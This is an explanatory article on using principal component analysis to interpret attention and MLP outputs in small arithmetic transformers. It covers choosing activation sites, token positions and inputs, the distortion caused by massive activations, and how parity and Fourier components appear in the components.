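# Interpreting principal components of attention and MLP outputs in small transformers

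## Transformer layers, principal components and parity

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into predictions by passing a list of vectors through a stack of layers. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it independently in the 1930s. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, run PCA on the vectors that a transformer's layers produce and try to identify the input property that each leading direction tracks. Researchers applied PCA to neural networks before transformers existed. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used it to follow the internal states of a simple recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues'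 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

In small transformers that do arithmetic, the leading principal components often correspond to familiar properties, such as whether a number is even or whether a column of digits produces a carry.

### What one layer adds

The model receives its input as tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. For arithmetic, these are usually single digits and operators. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) writes a three-digit addition as ten tokens: six digits, a plus sign, and three equals signs. The model outputs the three digits of the answer at the equals signs. A learned table called an embedding replaces each token with a vector of d numbers (d is 128 in Kruthoff's models). The model also receives information about each token's position, either as a second vector added to the first or inside the attention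 step.

From there on, every position has one running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the now standard way of thinking about it: each block reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. For the first layer, with h₀ as the embedding, this comes to two additions:

h₁′ = h₀ + Attn₁(h₀)

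h₁ = h₁′ + MLP₁(h₁′)

The term added in the first line is the attention output, and the term added in the second is the MLP output. A second layer does the same to h₁, so the stream then equals the embedding plus two attention outputs and two MLP outputs. An unembedding matrix converts the final stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can record any term and study it separately. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include. Barez and colleagues treat it as close to linear for any fixed input, with a scale factor that reweights the contributions.

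An attention block consists of several parallel heads. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' width, measures how strongly the first position should draw on the second. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix, which brings it back to width d. The result is the head output, and the attention output is the sum of all the head outputs. Textbooks usually describe joining the heads' averages end to end and multiplying the whole by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is algebraically the same.

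The MLP, or feed-forward network, works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. It computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ maps the stream to a set of hidden neurons, usually more numerous than the stream's dimensions, σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and W₂ maps back to width d. The activations of the hidden neurons and the MLP output are therefore different vectors, generally of different lengths, and only the MLP output enters the stream.

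Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, one head and a two-dimensional residual stream. Its tokens are the integers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and after each plus sign it must output the most recent even number. In the learned embedding, the six even numbers are spread out at the top of the plane, the five odd numbers cluster in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both groups. The head's queries and keys make the plus sign attend to even numbers, and the position vectors favour the most recent one. Mahajne and Moldwin could see all this without PCA by plotting the two coordinates. A 128-dimensional stream can't be plotted in full, so a researcher has to choose which directions to plot.

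### Why arithmetic, and why so few layers

In language, it is hard to say what the correct internal computation would be. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, call arithmetic "a cleaner setting" because the function from input to output is known and candidate algorithms can be written down. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, make a similar point that algorithmic tasks in general have a known algorithm against which to check a proposed mechanism. In an early success of this approach, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer for modular addition after finding periodic structure in its weights and activations.

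The inputs are also few enough to list. Kruthoff's data consist of the pairs of whole numbers whose sum is below 1,000. There are s + 1 pairs for each sum s, so the total is 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 examples. Grigsby and colleagues worked with an infinite group, the symmetries of a tiling of the plane by triangles, but could still list all 1,998 standard-form words of up to 36 letters. Researchers can also label each input exactly. They can calculate whether 47 is odd or whether 38 + 25 needs a carry, whereas labels such as "polite" or "about France" require judgment.

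Researchers tend to use the fewest layers that solve the task. Kruthoff found that all the two-layer models reached perfect accuracy on three-digit addition, while the one-layer models never did and were harder to interpret as a result. *Learning to grok* (2024) used two and four layers for a harder problem, in which the model must infer the rule of a modular calculation from examples in its prompt.

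An algorithm that solves the task correctly may not be the one the model uses. Grigsby and colleagues give the example of models of group multiplication, for which one team proposed an algorithm and a second team re-examined the question and proposed a different one.

### Principal components

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the standard construction. Stack n vectors of p numbers each as the rows of a matrix, and subtract the mean vector from every row. Call the centred matrix X. The covariance matrix is

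S = XᵀX / (n − 1)

Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any direction a of length 1, the list Xa gives the position of each data point along a, and the variance of that list is aᵀSa. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. (Without the restriction to length 1 the problem has no answer, since doubling a would quadruple the variance.) Solving the maximisation gives the condition

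Sa = λa

so a must be an eigenvector of S, a direction that S stretches without turning, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue λ. PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2 has the next largest and lies at right angles to PC1, and so on. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A data point's coordinate along a component is its score.

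PCA can be illustrated with four vectors, (5, 8), (1, 4), (7, 6) and (3, 2). Subtracting their mean, (4, 5), leaves (1, 3), (−3, −1), (3, 1) and (−1, −3). The squared first coordinates sum to 20, as do the squared second coordinates, and the products of the two coordinates sum to 12. Dividing these sums by n − 1 = 3 gives a covariance matrix with 20/3 on the diagonal and 12/3 off the diagonal. This matrix multiplies the vector (1, 1) by 32/3 and the vector (1, −1) by 8/3. PC1 therefore runs along (1, 1) and explains 80% of the variance, and PC2 runs along (1, −1) and explains the other 20%.

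The data do not determine principal components uniquely. The sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, so whether a group of points lands on the left or the right of a plot has no meaning. If two eigenvalues are equal, the data determine the plane that the two components span but not the axes within it.

### Remainders and the parity vector

A remainder is what is left over after division. Since 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, the remainder of 17 modulo 5 is 2, written 17 mod 5 = 2. Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum, as a clock does with hours. Parity is whether a number is even or odd, which is given by its remainder modulo 2. Because 10 is even, the last digit of an integer written in decimal determines its parity. The sum of two integers is even exactly when they are both even or both odd.

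Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write parity as a function, p(n) = (−1)ⁿ, which is +1 for even n and −1 for odd n. Its values over the ten digits form the parity vector, (+1, −1, ..., +1, −1). This vector has one entry for each input, so it is different from a direction in activation space, which has one entry for each of the stream's d dimensions. A direction carries parity if the inputs' scores along it rise and fall with (−1)ⁿ. Bai and colleagues found such a direction in a two-layer multiplication model, where PC1 of the final hidden state separates the even digits from the odd ones.

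The four vectors above show the same thing if they belong to the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| n | Vector | PC1 score | PC2 score | (−1)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 8) | +2.83 | −1.41 | +1 |
| 1 | (1, 4) | −2.83 | −1.41 | −1 |
| 2 | (7, 6) | +2.83 | +1.41 | +1 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | −2.83 | +1.41 | −1 |

The PC1 scores are 2.83 times the parity vector, and PC2 separates the two smaller numbers from the two larger. Parity comes first only because it moves the vectors further than number size does. If its effect were a quarter as large, parity would drop to PC2 with 20% of the variance, although anyone could still read it off perfectly. This dependence on variance is a weakness of PCA in larger networks. Barez and colleagues object that variance alone misses much of the information of interest, and that PCA forces its directions to be at right angles even though the underlying features may overlap.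 They cite benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour.

### Ablation and patching

A direction can encode parity without affecting the model's answer, so a researcher has to intervene on the model to test whether the direction matters. Ablation sets the output of part of the model to zero or an average to see what fails. Patching replaces an activation, or its coordinate along a direction, with its value on another input.

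In the four-vector example, ablating PC1 means setting every PC1 score to its average, which is 0. The vectors for 0 and 1 then both become (3, 6), those for 2 and 3 both become (5, 4), and no later layer could distinguish odd from even. Patching is more selective. Giving the vector for 2 the PC1 score of the vector for 1 turns it into (3, 2), which is the vector for 3. Zeroing the whole vector would produce (0, 0), which is far from the mean of (4, 5) and from anything the four inputs produce. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers using the mean slightly more principled.

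Darade and Thorat's results show why the tests are worth running. Their ten-layer transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must output that digit of N in base B. The standard method divides N by B to the power D and rounds down. A linear readout recovered this quotient from the residual stream at the token for D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced what the output positions read from that token with the corresponding activations from a prompt that differed in only one input. No answers changed when the prompts differed in N or B, but when they differed in D, 99.84% of the answers switched to those of the other prompt. Because the quotient depends on all three inputs, the output positions could not have been using it by that route, even though a linear readout could recover it.

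### Reading a PCA plot

A PCA plot places each input at its scores on two or sometimes three components. Because the plot is a projection, points that coincide in it may lie far apart in the dimensions it leaves out. For example, the inputs 0 and 2 above coincide when plotted on PC1 alone. Explained variance measures how much of the data's variation the plot keeps. Jolliffe and Cadima plot 88 fossil teeth, each with nine measurements, on two components that hold over 95% of the variance, so little is lost. Two components seldom capture that much of the variance in transformer data. In the two-layer model of *Learning to grok*, the top four components explain about 50% of the variance of the attention outputs in layer 1 and about 30% in layer 2.

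PCA receives no labels, so people have to supply the names for its axes and clusters. The palaeontologists used their knowledge of teeth to identify the first axis as "overall size" and one cluster as a species of early mammal. Kruthoff ran PCA on 20,000 random additions and coloured the same plot in two ways, by the digit at a given position and by where the sum needs a carry. A reader who saw only one version would interpret the axes differently from a reader who saw only the other.

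## Choosing the activations and computing their components

Before running PCA, a researcher has to choose the point in the layer, the token positions, and the inputs from which to collect vectors. Each choice can change which property PC1 represents, so these choices matter more than the calculation, which takes a few lines of code.

### Which vector to record

A layer offers five natural recording sites. For layer 1, in the notation used above, they are:

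| Site | Vector | Usual labels |
|---|---|---|
| One head's output | one head's term in Attn₁(h₀) | head output |
| Attention output | Attn₁(h₀) | attn_out |
| Stream after attention | h₁′ = h₀ + Attn₁(h₀) | resid_mid, post-attention |
| MLP output | MLP₁(h₁′) | mlp_out |
| Stream after the MLP | h₁ = h₁′ + MLP₁(h₁′) | resid_post, post-MLP |

A single head's output is the easiest to interpret, partly because it varies in fewer dimensions. In a 128-dimensional model with four heads of width 32, each head's output lies in a subspace of at most 32 dimensions, so at most 32 components have nonzero variance. The summed attention output shows what the whole block contributes, but it doesn't separate the heads' contributions, and opposite vectors from two heads cancel out.

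The larger choice is between a block's output and the stream after it. The output shows what the block contributed, and the stream shows what later layers have available to read. They differ by the skip connection, the path that carries the old stream past the block so that the two can be added. Writing a for the attention output, the covariance of the sum is

Cov(h₀ + a) = Cov(h₀) + Cov(a) + Cov(h₀, a) + Cov(a, h₀)

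Suppose that a position's own digit moves h₀ by ±4 along one axis, and that attention adds the parity of another digit as ±1 along a second axis. In PCA on the attention output, the other digit's parity explains 100% of the variance. In PCA on the stream after attention, PC1 is the position's own digit, with 16/17 or 94% of the variance, and the other digit's parity is PC2, with 6%. The last two terms of the formula matter when the block's output depends on what was already in the stream. In the extreme case where attention writes −h₀, its output varies as much as h₀ does, but the stream after it doesn't vary at all.

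The site where activations are collected can determine whether PCA finds anything, as a puzzle that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers shows. The puzzle is a one-layer transformer that reads three tokens. The first two are numbers from 0 to 112, the third is always the same symbol, and at that third position the model must output 0 or 1 according to a hidden rule. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Before attention, the residual stream at the last position is the same vector for every input, so its covariance matrix is zero and it has no components. *Sightline* (2026) notes that only attention moves information from one token position to another, so the MLP could not change this by itself.

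The first informative site is therefore the one after attention. Two researchers who took up the challenge ran PCA there and found that the first two components nearly separated the inputs labelled 0 from those labelled 1. Two directions in the plane of these components were enough to reproduce 97.4% of the model's labels. The boundary between the classes had a corner, and a second PCA on the stream after the MLP showed that the MLP had straightened it.

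In this puzzle, the attention output and the residual stream after attention have identical principal components. Because the last token is fixed, the two differ only by a constant vector, which centring removes. Their components can differ when the token varies. In the first layer of Kruthoff's addition models, for example, a position that holds a digit of one number attends to the matching digit of the other. According to Kruthoff, attention by itself only copies that digit, and the layer can add the two digits only because the skip connection supplies the position's own digit. Removing the information in the skip connection cut average accuracy over six runs to 0.13.

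It is often hard to tell whether a published plot shows a block's output or the residual stream after it. Kruthoff describes the same PCA as being on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and as being performed "after the attention and MLP of each layer". The first-layer plots group examples by whether two digits add up to at least ten. The output of a pure copier contains only one of the digits, so it couldn't produce this grouping. The plots therefore seem more likely to show the residual stream, although attention weights that depend on both digits might produce some of the same grouping.

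Labels vary in other papers too. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), "post-ATT" and "post-MLP" refer to the stream after each addition. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024), "MLP_out" appears to include the MLP's input, since that input has to be subtracted to isolate the MLP's contribution. Bai and colleagues use notation that is easier to follow, writing h with the superscript "2.mid" for the layer-2 stream after the heads and before the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses similar notation, with x_pre before attention and x_mid after it. Some models have no such midpoint. For example, GPT-J, a language model discussed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), runs attention and the MLP in parallel.

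### Which token positions

Kruthoff ran a separate PCA at each token position. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) instead pooled positions by stacking their vectors into one matrix. With M sequences of L tokens each, this matrix has M × L rows. Pooling puts every position on the same axes, so a researcher can compare positions directly.

If vectors from different positions are pooled, PC1 may reflect only token position. The covariance of the pooled vectors is the average covariance within each position plus the covariance of the position means. For example, if two positions have means at +3 and −3 on one axis, and parity moves the vectors at each position by ±1 on another axis, the pooled variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. PC1 then captures position, which accounts for 90% of the variance, while parity accounts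 for 10%. Within either position alone, parity would account for all the variance.

GPT-2 is an extreme case of this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, pooled vectors from the middle of the network and found that PC1 explained 96.66% of the variance. When they left out the first token of each text, the share fell to 3.89%. Replacing every vector's PC1 score with the overall average while the model ran raised the prediction loss from 3.929 to 4.728. Replacing it with the average for that token position raised the loss only to 3.933, so almost all the information the model used from PC1 depended only on position.

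Subtracting each position's own mean before pooling removes the position term from the covariance, but it doesn't correct for differences in how widely the vectors spread at each position. If a property depends on two positions, a researcher can also concatenate their vectors. *Learning to grok* concatenates a head's outputs at the two operands x and y, so each row has 2d numbers instead of d.

An analysis of a single position would naturally use the one where the model produces the part of the answer being studied. Kruthoff's second-layer plots use the positions of the three equals signs, and Bai and colleagues plotted the final hidden state at the step that predicts one digit of the product. Earlier positions can also be informative if the model stores intermediate results there.

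### Which inputs

The choice of inputs affects the components as directly as the choice of site does, because it changes how much each property varies. The puzzle above has few enough inputs to use them all, whereas Kruthoff used a random sample.

Even a complete list can be unbalanced. Kruthoff's limit on the sum allows a small first number to be paired with many more second numbers than a large one. The first number begins with 0 in 95,050 of the pairs (19%) and with 9 in only 5,050 (1%). A direction that separates numbers beginning with 9 from the rest would therefore have little variance simply because those numbers are rare. A researcher who wants to know how the model arranges the ten digits can sample each first digit equally often, but the explained variance then describes the balanced sample, not the data on which the model trained.

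The sample must also be large enough, because n centred vectors have at most n − 1 components with nonzero variance. For example, 50 vectors from a 128-dimensional stream give at most 49 such components. Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 vectors, with widths from 512 to 8,192 depending on the model.

The third option is to hold most of the input fixed and vary one part. Shai and colleagues did this with a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from five hidden processes that ran independently. Three of the processes emitted one of three symbols at each step, and two emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols had its own token, which gave a vocabulary of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, with nothing in the tokens to reveal that there were five parts. To find the directions belonging to one process, Shai and colleagues:

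1. fixed the symbol sequences of the other four processes and ran the model on many sequences of the chosen one;
2. subtracted the mean of the resulting vectors, which removed whatever the four fixed processes had contributed;
3. repeated this for many settings of the fixed processes, stacked all the centred vectors and ran PCA.

The same method suits arithmetic, where one can fix b and vary a. *Learning to grok* contains a related scan, in which the examples in the prompt stay fixed and only the last pair of numbers changes. The method works best when the parts of the input contribute separately to the vector. But when adding numbers, a 7 in the units column produces a carry next to a 5 but not next to a 2, so the variation caused by a partly depends on b. A single fixed value of b could miss this, which is a reason to use several.

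### Centring, scaling and averaging

Without centring, the first direction tends to point from the origin towards the mean. In the worked example above, skipping the subtraction gives a first direction within one degree of the mean vector (4, 5). That direction accounts for 96% of the total squared length, while the true PC1 explained 80% of the variance. The higher figure mostly reflects how far the cloud lies from the origin.

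Centring for PCA subtracts from each coordinate its average over all inputs. Layer normalisation instead subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation, so all vectors have the same length before a learned rescaling of the coordinates. A researcher can record the stream before or after this step. The normalised vector is the next block's input, while the unnormalised vector is a sum of block outputs, so each block's contribution to it is easy to calculate. The choice can greatly change the PCA results. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 64.01% of the variance at the output of the last layer and 5.97% after the final normalisation.

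Statisticians often divide each variable by its standard deviation when the variables have different units, such as centimetres and kilograms. The coordinates of a residual stream have no units, so there is usually no reason to rescale them individually. Rescaling would give coordinates that barely vary the same weight as those that vary a lot. Whitening rescales the components themselves to about the same variance. It can be useful before applying another method, but it leaves no leading component to interpret.

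Averaging activations by class, for example over all inputs with the same answer digit, reduces variation from everything else. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) used averaging on activations from a language model playing many games, because PCA on the individual games would have mixed the round-by-round pattern of interest with differences between games. It averaged over the games in which the model had made the same choice in the same round, and the top four components of these averages explained between 61% and 64% of the variance.

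Those percentages describe the averages, and the individual vectors may scatter widely around them. With few classes, the percentages can be high simply because there are few components. Ten digit averages have at most nine components, so the top four must explain at least 4/9 of the variance, or 44%, even if the vectors are noise. Averaging also gives PCA information about the labels, because the researcher chooses in advance which differences to keep. A plot of class averages is more convincing if the individual vectors show the same arrangement when projected onto the same axes.

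### How many components to read

A common way to choose is by cumulative explained variance, the share of variance that the first k components have together:

CEV(k) = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

The smallest k for which the first k components explain a set share of the variance, often 95%, is an estimate of how many dimensions the activations occupy. Shai and colleagues could compare this estimate with predictions. Describing what the past implies about the future of one of their hidden processes takes two numbers, so a model that represents the five processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A model that represents every joint combination of hidden states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242, of which 135 explain 95% of the variance.

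Shai and colleagues stacked the vectors from all positions, recorded after the last layer's MLP and before the final normalisation. At initialisation, about 100 components were needed to explain 95% of the variance. After training, 11 were needed, close to the prediction for separate tracking. The residual stream in this model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint alternative, so the low count might have reflected this limit. To check, they trained models with up to 480 dimensions, and these also favoured the separate form.

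They then tested whether each process had its own directions. They counted dimensions for one process at a time, with the other four fixed, and the five counts added up to 14. When they pooled all five sets of vectors before counting, they got 12. The two numbers would be equal if the processes shared no directions, so the directions overlapped slightly. The 95% threshold is a convention, and Shai and colleagues report that thresholds from 90% to 99% led to the same qualitative conclusions.

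The number of dimensions is a poor guide to which components are worth interpreting. In some of Kruthoff's runs, a later component corresponded to whether a carry was needed, but neither of the two leading components did. The variance of MLP outputs is often spread over many components, which makes any cut-off harder to justify for them.

Looking further down the list has its own risk, because with enough components and candidate labels, something will match by chance. Running the same analysis on untrained copies of the model shows how much structure comes from the architecture and the inputs alone, since even random weights give different tokens different vectors. To test the interpretation, one can keep the components fixed, shuffle the labels, and check whether the best match to the real labels beats the best match to shuffled ones over the same set of components. If the vectors are class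 averages, the shuffling has to come before the averaging.

In outline, the whole procedure is:

```
X = []
for x in inputs:                          # all, sampled, or one part varied
    X.append(record(model, x, site, position))

look at the length of each row            # are a few far above the median?
X = X - mean(X)                           # or the mean per position or context
U, s, V = svd(X)                          # columns of V are PC1, PC2, ...
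explained = s^2 / sum(s^2)
scores = X V                              # plot these, coloured by a label
k = smallest k with sum(explained[1..k]) >= 0.95

repeat on untrained copies of the model
repeat the search for matches with shuffled labels
```

The singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centered activations gives the same components as the covariance matrix without building that matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of the covariance matrix equals s²/(n − 1), where s is the corresponding singular value and n is the number of activation vectors.

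### When a few huge vectors take over

The step in this outline that looks at the length of each row guards against a failure that the others can miss. Some language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Early MLPs write them, and they help the model create attention sinks, tokens that absorb attention which a head has no better use for. Delisle and Tan measured their effect on PCA in Pythia-160M, using 65,705 stream vectors from 88 articles, and ran the same inputs through three untrained copies. With layers numbered from 0, the share of variance on PC1 was:

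| Recorded after | Trained model | Untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.02% | 4.49–4.88% |
| Layer 1 | 21.02% | 4.23–4.89% |
| Layer 2 | 59.39% | 3.90–5.04% |
| Layer 3 | 92.70% | 3.84–4.93% |
| Layer 4 | 93.28% | 3.81–4.55% |
| Layer 7 | 90.75% | 4.06–4.41% |
| Layer 9 | 78.05% | 4.06–4.57% |
| Layer 10 | 45.39% | 4.01–4.53% |

PC1's share of the variance stays above 90% from layer 3 to layer 7. Under a 90% threshold on cumulative explained variance, these 768-dimensional streams would appear one-dimensional. Comparing the model with its untrained copies doesn't reveal the problem either. The difference between 93% and 5% is strong evidence that the model learned something, but PC1 carries very little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on the layer-6 activations to sort texts by topic, sentiment or emotion. Average accuracy was 79.19% with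 the full vectors, 79.24% with PC1 removed and 38.57% with PC1 alone.

A few vectors can do this because variance grows with the square of distance from the centre. If one vector in a hundred lies 34 times as far from the centre as a typical vector, the direction towards those outliers accounts for about 92% of the variance. PC1 then mostly measures vector length. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between a vector's PC1 score and its length.

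The component isn't just noise, because the model's predictions depend on it. Setting the PC1 score to its average in Pythia-160M raised the prediction loss from 3.975 to 4.198. Recording the MLP output instead of the stream might not avoid the problem. Removing this one direction from the output of the layer-3 MLP raised the loss to 4.746, while removing a random direction left it almost unchanged at 3.976.

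The right remedy depends on where the huge vectors occur. Excluding the first position worked for GPT-2, but in Pythia-160M it reduced PC1's share of the variance only from 92.41% to 88.16%, because later tokens also had massive activations. Filtering by vector length can work better. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, excluding vectors more than five times as long as the median removed 0.8% of them and reduced PC1's share from 99.71% to 2.91%.

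A researcher can also exclude PC1 and recompute the other components' shares of the variance. After layer 3 of Pythia-160M, PC2 accounts for 0.81% of the total variance but 11% of the remaining variance.

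## Recognising parity and other periodic features in the components

PCA gives a direction and a list of scores for each component, but doesn't identify what the component represents. In models trained on arithmetic, the scores often rise and fall at regular intervals as the input number increases. Parity has the shortest period of these patterns, because its sign changes each time the input increases by one.

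Researchers have looked for such waves since at least 2023, when Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues published *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their transformer added numbers modulo 113. It represented each input by cosines and sines, which place the numbers on circles, and added b to a by rotating a's point b steps. The team confirmed this by ablating the Fourier components. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach from modular addition to other groups, which are sets of reversible operations such as the rearrangements of a list.

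### Why PCA finds waves

Take one vector for each number n from 0 to N − 1, such as the average activation for that number. Subtract the overall mean and stack the results as the rows of X. The covariance matrix compares the columns of X. The same components also follow from comparing the rows, using the N × N matrix of dot products G = XXᵀ, called the Gram matrix. If v is an eigenvector of G with length 1 and eigenvalue μ > 0, multiplying both sides of Gv = μv by Xᵀ gives

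XᵀX(Xᵀv) = μ(Xᵀv)

so Xᵀv points along a principal component. The scores along that component are √μ times v. The eigenvectors of G are therefore the patterns that appear in a PCA plot, apart from their scale.

Now suppose that the dot product of the vectors for n and m depends only on n − m modulo N. With N = 10, the digits 2 and 5 are then exactly as similar as 6 and 9, or as 9 and 2. Write this similarity as g(n − m). Each row of G is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. To find its eigenvectors, multiply it by the complex wave with entries e^(2πikn/N) and substitute r = n − m:

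Σₘ g(n − m) e^(2πikm/N) = e^(2πikn/N) Σᵣ g(r) e^(−2πikr/N)

The same wave comes out, multiplied by a sum that doesn't depend on n, so the wave is an eigenvector. Since g(r) = g(−r), the imaginary parts of the sum cancel, and the eigenvalue is

μₖ = Σᵣ g(r) cos(2πkr/N)

Frequencies k and N − k have the same eigenvalue, because the cosine is the same for both. Combining their two complex waves gives a Fourier pair of real waves, cos(2πkn/N) and sin(2πkn/N), with equal variance. Frequency 0 has no partner, but it is constant, so centring removes it. If N is even, frequency N/2 has no partner either. Its cosine is (−1)ⁿ and its sine is zero at every whole number n, so it contributes one component, the parity vector. Ten digits therefore give four pairs and the parity vector. These nine components are the most that ten centred vectors can have.

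If N is odd, there is no parity component, because adding N turns even numbers into odd ones. The highest frequency can still look like parity. For N = 113, the sine of frequency 56 equals −(−1)ⁿ sin(πn/113) and has a correlation of −0.90 with parity, while the cosine has a correlation of 0.01. In such a model, a component that roughly resembles parity may be half of a Fourier pair, in which case another component will have about the same variance.

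*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) proves the circulant result for word embeddings, including the unpaired alternating wave. In this setting the symmetry comes from text, because how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them, and the learned vectors for the months form a circle. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) uses the same mathematics in physics to link the components of systems on a regular grid to their Fourier transform. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument for word embeddings to many other symmetries; circles are the special case where the symmetry is cyclic.

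Modular addition is symmetric in that raising a by one and lowering b by one never changes a + b. Hwang and Park (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* that networks acquire such symmetries during training and that this shapes their embeddings. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, the first two principal components of the embeddings formed an approximate circle, and later pairs formed further circles. In 20 runs per task, networks reliably reached perfect test accuracy once their predictions violated the task's symmetries by less than a certain amount.

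Ordinary addition is only partly cyclic. The last digit of a sum depends on the digits' positions on a cycle of ten, but the carry depends on their size, and 9 and 0 are adjacent on the cycle but as far apart in size as two digits can be. A circulant Gram matrix therefore can't be assumed without checking each model. One way to check is to replace every entry of G with the average over all pairs with the same difference modulo N, and measure how much of the variation in G remains.

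### Ten digits and two amplitudes

Suppose a model codes each digit n with three numbers, its parity and its position on a circle of radius b at frequency 2:

x(n) = (a(−1)ⁿ, b cos(2π·2n/10), b sin(2π·2n/10))

The dot product of x(n) and x(m) is a²(−1)ⁿ⁻ᵐ + b² cos(2π·2(n − m)/10). It depends only on n − m, so the matrix of similarities is circulant. Over the ten digits, the variance is a² along the parity axis and b²/2 along each axis of the circle. (These figures divide by 10 instead of 9, which doesn't affect the percentages.) With a = 1, two values of b give:

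| | b = 1.2 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of parity | 1 (41.0%) | 1 (30.8%) |
| Variance of each circle axis | 0.72 (29.5%) | 1.125 (34.6%) |
| Rank of parity | PC1 | PC3 |

Parity moves from the first principal component to the third when b exceeds √2 (about 1.41). The code is otherwise unchanged. It holds the same information in both cases, and a linear readout can still recover every digit.

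In the second version, a plot of PC1 against PC2 would misleadingly suggest that the model represents only remainders modulo 5. At frequency 2, the digits n and n + 5 share a point on the circle, so the plot shows five points with two digits on each. The parity that separates 3 from 8 is in PC3, and without PC3 the model could not tell them apart. Bai and colleagues found the first ordering in their multiplication model, where parity and a frequency-2 pair place the digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism.

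A component's rank therefore reflects its amplitude and is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to read numbers from 1 to 1,000 and output the largest so far. PC1 of its embeddings explains 70% of the variance and rises almost perfectly with the number. When they gave one token the PC1 score of a larger number, the token won a comparison it should have lost at 40% of the relevant positions, but the model output that larger number less than 1% of the time. When they instead replaced everything except PC1, the model output the larger number at 92% of positions. The model identifies the number mainly from directions that together explain only 30% of the variance.

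The amplitudes are informative when they differ from what smoothness alone would produce. If similarity halves with each step around the cycle of ten digits, the eigenvalue formula gives 49% of the variance to the frequency-1 pair and 5% to parity, which comes last, as PC9. This fits the results of Karkada and colleagues, whose leading components are the slowest waves because similarity in their data falls off smoothly with distance. For parity to be PC1, digits an even distance apart must on average be more alike than digits an odd distance apart, which gradual change along a number line can't produce.

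### Arbitrary axes and signs

Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, the even digits may land on opposite sides of the plot in two training runs.

A Fourier pair leaves more freedom than this. For any angle φ,

cos φ · cos(2πkn/N) + sin φ · sin(2πkn/N) = cos(2πkn/N − φ)

The right-hand side is the same wave with a shifted starting point, and its variance is the same for every φ. PCA therefore doesn't determine φ, which depends on small irregularities in the data or rounding in the software. The plotted circle may be rotated or flipped as a result, but the distances between its points stay the same. It would be a mistake to interpret PC2 and PC3 separately, for example by describing PC2 as the component that separates 0 and 5 from the other digits, because only the plane they span is a property of the model.

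Variances that are nearly equal cause similar trouble. With b = 1.4 in the ten-digit code, the variances are 1, 0.98 and 0.98. A covariance of 0.02 between parity and one axis of the circle, which noise could easily produce, would tilt PC1 away from parity by 32°. PC1 would then look like an imperfect parity component, and a lower component would carry some of the missing parity. When several variances are this close, analysing the whole subspace that the components span is safer.

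### Labelling a component

The following procedure puts a label on a component and tests how easily the label could have arisen by chance:

1. Plot the leading components and colour the same plot by each candidate feature in turn, such as the number's size, parity or remainder modulo 5.
2. Correlate each component's scores with the cosine and sine of every frequency. If every number counts equally, add the two squared correlations to get the share of the component's variance at that frequency.
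3. Shuffle the numbers' labels many times, repeat the whole search each time, and compare the best real match with the best shuffled ones.
4. Train the model again from other random seeds and check whether the same kind of component appears.

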